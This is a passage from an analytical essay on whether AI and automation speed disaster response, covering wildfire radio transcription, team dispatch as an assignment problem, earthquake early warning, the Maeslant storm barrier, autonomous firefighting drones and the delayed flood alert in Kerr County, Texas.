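Aircraft and drones can shorten this wait by flying under the cloud. The World Food Programme reports that its DEEP tool took hours to analyse drone images after Hurricane Fiona in 2022, a task that had previously taken up to three weeks. By those figures, analysis was the slow step, and automating it saved much more time than avoiding the cloud.

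A damage map that is a few days old may be too late for rescuers, but it can still help with clearing debris, which takes far longer than a search for survivors. UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation lab, says that Jamaica's prime minister referred to its AI damage assessment when he briefed Parliament after Hurricane Melissa, and that the assessment helped get debris removal started. The UN Development Programme estimated that the storm had left 4.8 million tonnes of debris.

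A map's usefulness also depends on what else is missing. UNDP writes in *The Power of Data* (2026) that in the first hours after a major earthquake, reliable information is harder to find than machinery, money or willing helpers. That would support the first premise of the coordination argument, but UNDP is introducing its own assessment system, RAPIDA, and presents no comparison of these shortages. In Altadena, reviewers found shortages of both information and patrol cars on the same night.

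### From a radio call to an alert

Automated message routing usually has five stages. A system captures a radio call or text, transcribes any speech, and determines whether the message reports something new, such as a fire. It then looks for a location and sends the result to a person who can check it or act. Mistakes carry into later stages, so if the software transcribes a road name incorrectly, it may classify the message correctly and still send someone to the wrong valley.

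Watch Duty, a nonprofit wildfire app run by current and former firefighters, dispatchers and other responders, began using an AI tool in 2026 to help monitor fire radio. Its volunteer reporters each listen to up to 20 local channels. Much of this traffic is still analogue, with engine noise and static. According to Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026), a Google team spent six months with the nonprofit and used more than 20,000 hours of old recordings to build the tool. It runs on Google's Gemini model, cleans up the sound, produces searchable text and notifies reporters of possible new fires in under 30 seconds. The reporters verify each fire before they alert the app's users.

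Google says that the tool cut the word error rate on poor-quality radio audio from 38% to 22.34%. Engineers calculate this rate by comparing a machine's transcript with a correct one:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the machine got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. A fall from 38% to 22.34% removes about two-fifths of the errors, but still leaves more than one for every five words spoken.

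Some words, such as those giving a location, matter far more than others. If a location takes four words to say and errors fall evenly and independently, the chance that all four are transcribed correctly would rise from about 15% to about 36%. These percentages are only an illustration, because real errors cluster in noisy stretches and the software may do better on place names it has processed before. Because key words can be wrong, a reporter may need to play back the audio before warning anyone. A garbled transcript can still be useful if it contains enough of the right words to make her listen.

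For that reason, the more important figures would be how many new fires the tool misses and how many false signals it sends, but Google's post gives neither. The post reports that the tool transcribes more than 200 hours of speech a day from about 400 channels, which no group of volunteers could easily listen to, and that reporters' satisfaction with their transcription tools rose from 35.3% to 92.3%. All these figures come from the company that built the tool and supplies its model.

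Google also reports that when the Railroad Fire started at night in Washington State in July 2026, the tool transcribed and flagged the first dispatch in under 30 seconds. Watch Duty's team checked the report and sent its first overnight Critical Alert, which sounds even when a phone is set to do not disturb. Google says the alert helped residents leave before flames reached homes.

This is the most direct report here of AI shortening the time between a message and people acting on it, but it covers a single fire that Google chose to describe. Measuring the time saved would require the time of the alert and a fair estimate of when a volunteer would have heard the dispatch without the tool. The tool may have saved a lot of time if nobody was listening to that channel, and little if someone was. Residents may also have learned of the fire from neighbours or the county.

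The division of work at Watch Duty fits the third premise well. Software monitors more channels than people can, and a person checks whether the fire is real before sending an alert that could wake thousands of residents. The alert goes to the nonprofit's own users, so its reporters don't have to wait for a county official to authorise it. A county that used the same software for its own alerts might still need an official's permission.

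Transcribing radio traffic would have helped less in west Altadena. Commanders heard the crew's 2:18 a.m. radio report live, so a transcript could not have informed them sooner. At best, staff at the emergency management office might have read the report and begun drafting alerts while the commanders were still deciding.

### Sending each team to the right site

Dispatchers often send the nearest free team to each request as it comes in. This is quick and usually sensible, but it can work badly when several requests arrive together. Suppose two teams have to cover two collapsed buildings, with these travel times in minutes.

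| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 | 12 |
| Team B | 15 | 40 |

Team A is nearest to site 1, so a dispatcher who deals with that site first sends A there. Team B then has to drive 40 minutes to site 2, and the two journeys take 50 minutes in total. If she instead sends A to site 2 and B to site 1, the journeys take 12 and 15 minutes, or 27 in total.

Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Let c(i,j) be the time team i needs to reach site j, and let x(i,j) be 1 if team i goes to site j and 0 if it does not. The task is to minimise

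Σ c(i,j) x(i,j), added up over all teams and sites,

while giving each team one site and each site one team. Two teams and two sites allow only two plans, which a dispatcher could compare on paper. Ten teams and ten sites allow 3,628,800. Efficient methods for finding the best plan date from the 1950s, so this step needs no AI. Machine learning is more likely to help with the numbers that go into it, for instance by estimating travel times on damaged roads or recognising that three callers are describing the same building.

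The best plan also depends on what the agency wants to minimise. In the example, the plan with the better total makes site 1 wait 15 minutes instead of 10, which could be the wrong choice if someone there is bleeding heavily. Suppose a minute's delay at site 1 matters w times as much as a minute's delay at site 2. The weighted total wait is 10w + 40 if the nearest team goes to site 1 and 15w + 12 if the teams are swapped, so swapping is better only while w is below 5.6. Software can calculate these totals, but someone has to choose w, which means deciding how to compare one person's risk with another's.

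Errors in the data can matter just as much. If a landslide blocks the road from team A to site 2, the 12-minute trip may take 45. Swapping the teams would then take 60 team-minutes, which is worse than sending the nearest team first. The swap is better only if A can reach site 2 in under 35 minutes. A system that relies on yesterday's road map could therefore recommend the worse plan without any sign of an error.

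To make such a plan across agencies, a system needs each team's current position, skills, equipment and availability. It also needs the location and urgency of each request, and some information about the roads. A city, a county and a volunteer rescue group may hold this data in separate dispatch systems. The agencies need an agreement to share the data, and software that describes a "rescue team" the same way in each system.

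They also need permission to act on the answer. Suppose team A and site 1 belong to a city, while team B and site 2 belong to the county. The best plan sends each team to the other's site, so residents at the city's site wait five minutes longer and those at the county's site wait 28 minutes less. A chief who answers to the city may refuse unless the two governments have agreed in advance to share teams. A coordination aid can find the swap in a fraction of a second, but it cannot order either chief to make it.

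This limits how far the third premise applies to resource matching. A matching aid can remove the time people spend searching for a free team and comparing plans, but not a dispute about whose team should go. HASTE and Watch Duty's tool don't assign teams, so their results don't show how often such disputes arise or how much time better matching would save.

### How much of this has anyone tested in the field?

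Research on AI in emergencies has concentrated on building systems. For *AI in Disaster Medicine*, a review published in August 2026, Peralta, Msheik and colleagues found 168 studies of AI in disasters and other health emergencies up to the end of that January. These included work on predicting surges of patients, sorting casualties and allocating resources. Most researchers had tested their systems only on their own data or in simulations. Thirteen studies reported external validation, which means testing a system on data from somewhere other than where it was developed. Two reported prospective validation in the real world, which means tracking a system's performance on new cases as they occur.

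These numbers don't show that the other systems fail. Disasters are rare and unpredictable, so a team with a good tool may wait years to test it in one. The review covered only English-language publications on disaster work connected to health care, which excludes most damage mapping. Within that field, though, it suggests that claims that AI speeds up emergency care usually rest on laboratory results.

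Testing of AI products for emergency management lags far behind the market. In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed products that could support this work in the United States. They found 1,179 products from 717 companies and classed 53% as serving response. They relied on public information, which language models helped collect and people checked, and did not test how well the products work.

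Their most awkward finding for the coordination view is that the market consistently underserves coordination between organisations. If most avoidable delay lies between agencies, products are scarce where, on that view, AI would be most useful. Companies may have missed an opportunity, or the gap may reflect how agencies buy software. A county that buys a mapping tool can use it the next day, but a tool for sharing teams is of little use until neighbouring counties use it too. Such tools may be rare because they are hard to sell, even if they would be very useful once everyone had them.

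Most of the products also need a continuous internet connection. Jensen and colleagues warn that disasters can disrupt that connection, along with the staff and data that many products depend on. One product in five needs another product to work. About two-thirds of the companies don't publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help, which an emergency manager might need overnight. A county that replaces its paper lists and radio procedures with such a product could respond more slowly than before when the phone masts fail.

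Workshops with practitioners can help identify what to build, but they don't test whether it works. In spring 2025 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, held three exercises in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle on the emergency operations centre of the future. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) reports that small groups of emergency managers and other public safety staff first identified their most serious problems. They then chose cards describing what a new technology could do, how it would look and how a person would control it, and discussed how a fully working version might change their jobs.

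The groups produced profiles of 13 imagined tools, including one for shared situational awareness and one for generating warnings in real time. They were working on mitigation, the long-term effort to reduce damage before a disaster, so the profiles are an indirect guide to what would help during a rescue. Participants said that cooperating across jurisdictions was one of their main difficulties and that poor links between agencies prevent efficient use of resources. The most common reason they gave for rejecting a technology was that staff might not know how to use it. They also feared relying too much on technology, which is consistent with the preference for aids among the emergency managers at Aspen Digital's workshops.

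In PNNL's later summary, *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025) conclude that a lack of effective situational awareness among everyone involved hinders response and recovery. This finding draws on what practitioners told the laboratory, and they are well placed to notice the problem. Barr and colleagues also say that AI has the potential to "revolutionize" situational awareness by combining data from separate systems, but the exercises could not test that prediction because no group had a working system to try.

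A different kind of study would be needed to show that AI gets help to people faster. A dispatch centre could use a matching tool only in randomly chosen weeks and record, in every week, the time from each first report to a team's arrival. Ordinary house fires and road accidents would supply enough cases, but a tool that saves minutes on a normal night may do worse when the roads are flooded and the network is down. Measuring lives saved would be harder, because survival also depends on injuries, buildings and hospital care, and no two large disasters are alike. Researchers would need arrival times and medical outcomes from many large disasters, including those in which the tool failed.

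## The case for machines that act without waiting for approval

Damage maps, radio transcripts and matching tools leave the action to a person. Other disaster systems act on their own, and the agencies that run them deliberately set them up that way. People who want AI to act in disasters can draw two arguments from these systems. The argument from speed is that some dangers arrive before an official could finish reading a message. The argument from reliability is that requiring an official's approval can make a response more likely to fail even when there is plenty of time, because the official may be asleep, out of reach or mistaken.

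Earthquake early warning best supports the argument from speed, and the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam best supports the argument from reliability. Supporters of autonomous firefighting drones, which competed in Alaska in June 2026, argue mainly from speed, but the drones are still experimental.

### Why an earthquake warning can't wait for a person

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. The faster P waves rarely do much damage, but the S waves that follow shake buildings much harder. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, uses the gap between them. Sensors near the source detect the P waves, and software estimates where the earthquake began and how large it is. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, phone networks and other partners automatically send an alert to places the S waves have not yet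 reached.

The warning time at a place D kilometres from the source is roughly

warning time = D/v_S − d/v_P − t,

where v_S and v_P are the speeds of the two waves, d is the distance the P waves must travel to reach enough sensors, and t is the time needed for processing and delivery. Suppose that S waves travel at 3.5 km a second and P waves at 6, that enough sensors lie within 20 km, and that processing and delivery take 5 seconds. The S waves need 28.6 seconds to reach a city 100 km away. The P waves reach the sensors after 3.3 seconds and the alert arrives 5 seconds later, so people in the city get about 20 seconds of warning. In the 8.3 seconds before the alert, the S waves have already covered 29 km, and anyone closer than that gets no warning.

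Now suppose an officer has to approve each alert and takes 15 seconds, which would be quick for someone reading signals from several sensors. The city then gets 5 seconds of warning. The area without warning now extends 82 km from the source and covers almost eight times as much ground as before. Shaking generally weakens with distance, so many of the people who most need a warning live in that area.

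When a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck near Napa, California, in August 2014, a test version of the ShakeAlert early-warning system issued a warning 5.4 seconds after the earthquake began. By then, the S waves had already reached Napa and Vallejo. Berkeley had 5 seconds of warning and San Francisco had 8, so if a person had taken ten seconds to approve the alert, it would have reached both cities too late.

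Machines can often make better use of a few seconds' warning of an earthquake than people can. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's commuter railway, first connected to ShakeAlert in 2012 and uses its alerts to brake trains automatically. Other organisations can use the alerts to shut off gas lines, keep cars off bridges or open fire station doors.

Suppose a train is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, and its brakes reduce that by 1 metre a second every second. If it brakes as soon as an earthquake alert arrives, 20 seconds before the strong shaking, it will have slowed to 36 km/h when the shaking starts. If a controller spends 15 of those seconds confirming the alert, the train will still be moving at 90 km/h, with more than six times as much kinetic energy. Braking for a false alarm would make the train a few minutes late and might knock over a standing passenger.

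### Missed and false alerts

ShakeAlert made several mistakes when a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck Antelope Valley, a rural area with few sensors near the California-Nevada border, in 2021. The software took 25 seconds to issue an alert, by which time S waves travelling at 3.5 km a second would have covered almost 90 km. It also mistook the earthquake for three smaller ones, the largest of magnitude 4.8, and placed one of them near Stockton, far to the west. Wireless Emergency Alerts, which reach phones without an app, require an estimated magnitude of at least 5.0, so none went out.

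Sometimes a warning system sends no alert because it is following its instructions. When earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, a public warning app for Los Angeles sent no alerts. The city explained that the shaking expected there was below the app's threshold. Officials had made that decision when they set the threshold, though residents who felt the shaking may have considered the lack of an alert a failure.

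On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reported that phones buzzed hundreds of miles from the supposed epicentre. According to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, USGS thought this was probably its first report of an entirely fictitious earthquake.

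USGS's preliminary explanation, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), describes several faults that occurred together. Three sensors appeared to detect shaking because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth sensor was faulty, and a fifth picked up local noise in a city. The software interpreted the five signals as one earthquake, and the safeguards against such errors did not stop the alert.

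FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reports that ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors before it issues an alert. This rule protects very well against false alerts if sensors fail independently. If each of four sensors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a bad signal at a given moment, all four would do so together only once in a trillion moments. But a single fault can sometimes corrupt several sensors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a shared link with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of failing could corrupt three of the sensors, a false alert would need only one more fault, and its chance would rise to one in a million.

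Staff watch ShakeAlert around the clock, but that day they could check the data only after the alert had gone out. They then judged the alert false and withdrew it. This arrangement is level 7 on Parasuraman and his colleagues' scale, at which a machine acts and then informs a person. An officer who had to approve alerts might have stopped the false one, but would also delay every real one. USGS has chosen to improve the software instead, and says it will keep the requirement for extremely fast alerts.

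### A storm barrier that closes without an order

The Maeslant Barrier stands at the entrance to the New Waterway, the canal that connects Rotterdam's port with the North Sea. Its two gates normally stay open so that ships can pass. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, explains in *Maeslant Barrier* that the gates close when the forecast water level exceeds 3.0 metres near Rotterdam or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht, measured from a Dutch reference level close to average sea level. Nobody has to approve the closure, but a team watches the process and can intervene.

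Wijbrans, Buve and colleagues (2008) write in *Software Engineering with Formal Methods* that a program called BOS decides entirely on its own when to close and open the barrier and can carry out both operations without people. During a closure, other software floods the docks and opens their doors. Machines on the banks then push the gates into the canal, where they fill with water and sink to the bottom within two hours. In some storms the gates must float up again to release river water and then close a second time.

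The barrier's builders made the closure procedure completely automatic to avoid failures through human error. In *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, a dissertation funded by Rijkswaterstaat, Mooyaart (2025) traces this design to a requirement that the barrier fail to close no more than once in 1,000 requests. Speed does not explain the design, because the software works from forecasts, so an official could approve a closure by telephone with hours to spare.

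A simple calculation shows how a requirement for approval could make that target unreachable. Let p be the chance that the automatic system fails, and h the chance that an official fails to approve a necessary closure because nobody can reach her or she misjudges the forecast. If a closure needs both the machine and the official, the chance that the barrier stays open is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − h),

which is close to p + h when both are small. If p is 1 in 1,000 and h is 1 in 100, the barrier stays open about 11 times in 1,000, eleven times the limit.

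If the official is instead a backup who can close the barrier when the automatic system fails, the barrier stays open only if both fail. The chance of that is p × h, or 1 in 100,000 with the same hypothetical figures. This assumes that the two failures are unrelated, but a storm that damages equipment and blocks roads could cause both. Even so, the calculation shows that requiring a person's approval adds another way for a closure to fail, while making her a backup adds a chance to correct a failure.

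An approver could also prevent an unnecessary closure, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Closing the barrier without need would keep ships out of Europe's largest port, which would be expensive but far less serious than leaving Rotterdam open to the sea.

### How likely the barrier is to fail

Automation did not make the barrier as reliable as its designers intended. Soon after completion, experts inside Rijkswaterstaat said that it did not meet the requirement of at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failed closure. Mooyaart reports that a 2003 analysis put the chance at about 1 in 10.

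Most of the gap came from the assumptions behind the original estimate. The designers had used a single failure probability for all the software tasks together, while the new analysis used a separate one for each task. Even the lowest of these was higher than the designers' figure for all the tasks together. The designers had also assumed a rigorous safety organisation that Rijkswaterstaat had not set up.

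Rijkswaterstaat judged that it could not reach a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It relaxed the requirement to 1 in 100 after a study found that doing so would mean raising only 6 to 12 km of dikes. To meet the new figure, it focused maintenance on the greatest risks and made formal arrangements for staff to repair faults during a closure. If the automatic system failed one time in ten, staff would have to fix nine out of ten failures in time to reach 1 in 100 by repairs alone. Rijkswaterstaat thus brought people back into a procedure from which the designers had removed them to avoid human error. Staff have hours to prepare for a storm surge, but they would not have that time before an earthquake.

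Barrier managers have struggled to meet even the relaxed requirement, and Rijkswaterstaat's reliability experts say the current assessment misses important kinds of failure. In a master's thesis, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure*, Waasdorp (2025) estimated that including the missing events could make the probability of a failed closure anywhere from half to ten times the current estimate. If the official figure were 1 in 100, the true one could be anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10. The estimate is uncertain partly because nobody has verified how reliably staff would intervene. The failure rate matters in Rotterdam, where Mooyaart found that failures to close account for more than 70% of the expected frequency of floods.

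Actual storms provide little evidence about the failure rate. *World's largest storm surge barrier closes for first time during storm* (MacErlean, 2024) describes the barrier's closure during Storm Pia on 21 December 2023 as its first in a storm since its completion in 1997. However, Rijkswaterstaat dates the first closure to 2007, and Wijbrans and colleagues describe an autonomous operation in November of that year. Even if both count, a barrier that failed one time in ten would have an 81% chance of closing both times. Rijkswaterstaat would need about 300 closures without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 100.

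### Checking the software without a storm

Storms are rare, so engineers have to look for faults in other ways. Ordinary software tests try particular situations, while formal verification uses a mathematical model of the software to prove that a property holds in every situation the model can reach, or to find a case where it fails.

*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to BesW, the program that controls the barrier's pumps, valves and doors. Two of the five researchers work for Rijkswaterstaat, which plans to replace the barrier's control software. The team turned a design document containing 15,000 lines of low-level code into a model with about 500 trillion possible states. They then checked 40 properties, such as a rule that the procedure for opening a dock door finishes only when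 at least two switches show that the door is open.

Thirty-six properties held immediately. Three more held after the researchers refined them, including one that barrier experts had deliberately misstated to see whether the method would detect the error. The last concerned a function that the designers had dropped since an earlier specification. The work also exposed a fault in the design document that allowed the software, if some pumps malfunctioned, to switch on more pumps than the power supply could support. A fault like this could easily go unnoticed during years of normal operation and appear only in a storm when several pumps were broken.

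The check was limited to a model that used a representative selection of water levels and excluded some combinations of pump and valve failures. It covered the program that moves the barrier but not BOS, which decides when to close it. Beers and colleagues note that other researchers had found some discrepancies between part of the BOS code and its specification. Even a perfect proof about the software could not establish that the forecast is right or that a pump will start.

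### Drones that find and put out fires

The organisers of XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million competition, apply the argument from speed to wildfires, a much less predictable danger. *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026), an announcement by PG&E, one of the sponsors, says wildfires now exceed "what traditional human-driven systems can handle". It says autonomous systems could detect and fight fires four times as fast as current best practice, though this was a hoped-for figure that had not been measured.

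The finals took place near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. According to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), each team had to monitor 1,000 square kilometres for eight hours and put out up to three small fires within ten minutes of ignition, without human intervention. The machines also had to leave decoys such as barbecues and campfires alone.

The three teams that competed used different methods:

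- Anduril, a defence company, watched for heat from a tower and from aircraft. Its software combined the readings and sent the nearest drone to drop balls of fire retardant.
- Dryad, a German company, used 170 gas sensors to detect smouldering before flames appeared. One drone checked the location and another dropped water.
- AURA Foresight put cameras on raised platforms and estimated a fire's position from several views. A small drone then confirmed the fire before larger ones went to put it out.

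Suppose detection takes five of the ten minutes and drones fly at 60 km/h. Each drone can travel 5 km in the remaining five minutes, so covering 1,000 square kilometres would take at least 13 bases, even with no overlap. If a person takes two minutes to approve each flight, the range falls to 3 km and the number of bases rises to at least 36. If approval takes only 15 seconds, 15 bases could be enough. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for skipping approval here than it is for earthquakes. A well-staffed control room could approve flights without slowing the system much, but someone would have to be on watch at every hour of the fire season.

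Nobody won the $3.5 million grand prize. Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* describes how Anduril failed to detect either of its first two test fires and decided to try again with less than two hours left. Of the five finalists announced in January, only Anduril and Dryad completed the contest. AURA had joined late to fill a vacant place. Wildfire Quest withdrew hours before its test, after aviation regulators had refused to approve its original container for dropping water.

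XPRIZE (2026) awarded Anduril $1.2 million for first place and a $1 million bonus for the speed and precision of its detection. Dryad received $800,000 for showing that its system could work autonomously from start to finish, and AURA received $500,000 for detecting a fire within the ten-minute limit. Anduril's bonus suggests that its final attempt went better than the first two. But XPRIZE does not report how long any team took to put out a fire, so the results are weaker evidence about suppression than about detection.

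Even a winning system might have been too slow on the most dangerous days. The University of Maryland's *Team Crossfire Continues to Build Autonomous Wildfire Suppression Systems Despite Semifinals Loss* (2026) reports that fire protection engineers think ten minutes may not be fast enough, depending on the wind. The university's team had just lost in the semifinals, so its engineers know the task well but may not be impartial.

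If a fire front advances 2 metres a minute, it moves 20 metres in ten minutes, and a few loads of water might still put the fire out. At 30 metres a minute, it moves 300 metres in that time, and the fire is then far too large for a small drone. XPRIZE notes that a drone can extinguish a fire only in its earliest stage. Strong wind may also ground the drones, as it did every firefighting aircraft on the first evening of the Eaton fire. The university's article suggests a more modest use in built-up areas, where fires spread more slowly and drones could hold them back while firefighters evacuate residents.

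### What makes these systems easier to trust

The case for autonomy is strongest for machines with a narrow job. ShakeAlert sends a warning, and the Maeslant Barrier closes a waterway. Neither decides which hospital to evacuate or whose house to save. Because each can do little, engineers can study most of the ways it might go wrong and estimate the consequences of a mistake.

Both systems also act on conditions that their operators have published. If the barrier closes, anyone can compare the forecast with the 3.0-metre threshold and see whether it should have done so. An official's judgement is harder to check in this way, as the disagreement over who said what during the Eaton fire showed. (A fixed condition could also give a person permission to act, which is a separate proposal.)

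It is also clear who must answer for mistakes. Graff reports that after the false alert in Nevada, California lawmakers demanded an explanation from USGS, which published one within six weeks. The law sets a maximum probability of a failed closure for four Dutch storm surge barriers, Mooyaart notes, but few emergency officials work under a numerical limit on how often they may fail to act.

Finally, engineers have tested these systems more thoroughly than most emergency technology. Liu and colleagues reviewed emergency automation and found that researchers had done little to verify decision algorithms and had not tested systems enough under uncertain conditions. The barrier's history suggests that serious testing leads to a much lower estimate of reliability than the builders gave, followed by several years of improvements. A county that bought an autonomous system without such tests might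 never learn that the system's failure rate was 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

The firefighting drones only partly meet these standards. Dropping water on a fire is a narrow action, and the finals were a demanding test. But no simple threshold separates a dangerous fire from a campfire. The University of Maryland's team trained its software on 40,000 images to tell the two apart, and that kind of decision is harder to check than a water level. Responsibility is also unsettled outside a competition. Lori Moore-Merrell, a former head of the US Fire Administration, said at the finals that policy, purchasing and operating standards have to catch up with the technology.

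### Do fixed control systems tell us anything about AI?

A critic can reply that ShakeAlert and the Maeslant Barrier are fixed control systems, closer to a fire sprinkler than to an AI that chooses among options. People set the action and the threshold years in advance, and the machine only detects when that threshold is reached. On this view, the two systems show that officials can safely make some decisions early, but not that a machine can be trusted to make new ones during a disaster.

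The objection is right about how these systems choose actions. Neither could respond to a situation its designers had not foreseen, and the most ambitious claims about advanced AI concern such situations. But the systems have to interpret more than the objection implies. ShakeAlert infers an earthquake's size and location from a few seconds of data, and its errors in Antelope Valley and Nevada both arose in that inference. A fixed threshold did not prevent them, because the software compared the threshold with a wrong estimate. So these systems provide evidence about letting machines act on uncertain interpretations, including how that can fail.

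Supporters of autonomy can also point to the drones, which make more of their own decisions. Anduril's software decides which reports to treat as credible and which aircraft to send, and the aircraft adapts its approach on the way. A coordination aid might match resources in this way for a dispatcher, but here the machines coordinate with one another in order to act, without a dispatcher.

This answer challenges the case for coordination aids, which depends on the assumption that a faster actor would still have to wait for the others. If one system includes the sensors, the software and the drones, it may have no others to wait for. A single owner also avoids the dispute between two fire chiefs over whose team should go, because all the aircraft belong to the same fleet.

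However, the drones with the most freedom to choose also have the weakest record, and they flew in conditions that required much less coordination than usual. University staff managed the airspace, and volunteers stood beside the fires to put out any that the drones missed. At a real wildfire, the drones would share the airspace with crewed aircraft and might drop their loads near crews on the ground. The incident commander would have to know where the drones were going and keep other aircraft out of their way, so drones that needed no approval to fly could still have to wait for the airspace to clear.

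## The case for automating permission to act

A coordination aid can give an official better information, but she still has to approve any action. People who want to automate permission argue that this approval is often the slow step. A clearer map doesn't help a firefighter who already knows the road is under water and is waiting for a supervisor to approve a warning. If a rule or a machine gave permission instead, they argue, coordination itself would become faster.

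The argument depends on approval taking up much of the delay. The time between a request for a public alert and the alert itself is

a + q + s,

where a is the approval delay, q is how long the approved request waits until someone is free to deal with it, and s is the time needed to write and send the message. Automating permission cuts a to almost nothing and leaves q and s as they were. If approval takes 30 minutes and the rest takes 10, the alert goes out after 10 minutes instead of 40. If approval takes 1 minute and the rest takes 38, residents get the alert 1 minute sooner.

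### The flood in Kerr County

The flood of 4 July 2025 in Kerr County, Texas, looks at first like a clear case of people dying because approval came too late. Ten to fifteen inches of rain fell on the hills above the Guadalupe River, which runs past summer camps and the small community of Hunt. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) counts 117 confirmed deaths in the county and two people still missing. Twenty-seven of the dead were campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' camp about five miles upstream of Hunt.

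The times below come mainly from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) and from KPRC's report on the sheriff's testimony to legislators, *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025). CodeRED is a commercial system that sends texts and recorded calls to people who have signed up.

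| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | The weather service issues a flash flood warning, which also goes to mobile phones |
| 2:53 | An inn tells dispatchers that water is coming over the riverbank |
| About 3:00 | The river at Hunt reaches flood stage |
| 3:30 | A family on a roof asks for rescue by air |
| 3:38 to 3:43 | Forecasters call the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office and reach neither |
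| 3:57 | Callers from Camp Mystic say they are stranded on a hill |
| 4:03 | The weather service declares a flash flood emergency |
| 4:22 | A firefighter asks for a CodeRED alert to Hunt |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves the alert, according to the sheriff |
| 5:01 | The sheriff's office sends the alert, according to the sheriff |
| 5:10 | The gauge at Hunt records 37.52 feet, its last reading |

A recording of the 4:22 request made the approval step notorious. The firefighter asked whether the county could send a CodeRED alert telling Hunt residents to find higher ground. The dispatcher replied, "We have to get that approved with our supervisor," according to *Kerr County leaders not ready to answer questions on delayed CodeRED Alert*, a report by the San Antonio television station KSAT. The earliest alert KSAT could confirm reached a Hunt resident at 5:34, more than 20 minutes after the gauge's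 last reading.

Two dispatchers were on duty, but the county's senior officials gave no help at that hour. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that Sheriff Larry Leitha was asleep until a deputy called him at 4:20. The emergency management coordinator, William Thomas, was at home sick and woke at about 5:30. County Judge Rob Kelly, who headed emergency management, was at a lake house near Austin and woke between 5:00 and 6:00.

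### When the alert went out

Published accounts differ on when the alert went out. County records obtained by The Texas Tribune show a CodeRED message at 4:40 that reached 1,113 users and told people in Hunt near the river or Highway 39 to evacuate or get to high ground. The Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025) reports that the city of Kerrville's records have a nearly identical message at 5:02, which fits the sheriff's time of 5:01. CBS News' *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization* reports that the county had still not sent the alert by 5:11.

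The 5:34 message that KSAT found was probably a forwarded federal warning, not the alert the firefighter requested. It told the resident that a flash flood warning covered her address, and it did not mention Highway 39. The weather service issued a new flash flood warning that same minute, and CodeRED had already carried the service's 1:14 warning. The requested alert had probably gone out earlier, to people whose messages KSAT had not seen.

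That leaves 4:40 and 5:02. The county may have sent the message twice, or one record may show when staff created it and the other when a Kerrville official received it. CBS News' later time seems to come from recordings of radio traffic, and a dispatcher might never have mentioned sending the alert over the radio. KSAT reported early on that some residents heard nothing until 10:04, which could be true even if others received the alert sooner. The best estimate is therefore that the alert went out 18 to 40 minutes after the request, not the 72 minutes that the 5:34 message suggests.

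### What held the alert up

If the sheriff's timeline is right, approval took one minute of that time, and the other 17 to 39 minutes came after the sergeant had said yes. The one-minute figure deserves some caution, because it comes from the office whose conduct legislators were examining, and neither KSAT nor CBS News reports hearing the approval on the recordings. But the sheriff had little reason to invent it, because a quick approval makes the long wait afterwards harder to excuse.

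Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025) reports that Leitha attributed the wait to overwhelmed dispatchers. His figures support this. Between 4:22 and 5:01, two people handled 19 calls for help and 168 radio transmissions, or one every 12 or 13 seconds. Ligon's *Kerr County officials give timeline of emergency response to flooding* reports a larger figure from the same hearing, more than 600 calls in the first few hours. Leitha's counts for 1:14 to 5:01 add up to only 76 calls and 304 radio transmissions, so the 600 probably covers a longer period or includes radio traffic. On either count, the approved alert was delayed until somebody had time to write it.

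The absence of senior officials probably caused more delay than the approval did. Dispatchers knew by 3:30 that a family was on a roof, but there is no record of anyone asking for a CodeRED until 52 minutes later. A coordinator who was awake could have asked for one, or sent one, while the dispatchers answered the phone. In neighbouring Kendall County, the coordinator was uneasy enough to be up at midnight watching the weather, and opened the emergency operations centre at 4:00 without needing a new rule about permission.

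Kerr County already had something close to automated authority on paper. Its 2020 emergency plan tied a flash flood warning to "High Readiness", in which the county's actions "may include" telling the public and evacuating low-lying areas. The weather service issued that warning at 1:14. The plan also named deputies for absent officials: the longest-serving county commissioner for the judge, and the fire marshal for the coordinator. None of this produced an alert, because the plan allowed people to act but didn't require them to, and nobody had told a deputy to stay up. State investigators concluded that the coordinator was asleep "with no delegate at the watch", according to KSAT's *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven't addressed training* (2026).

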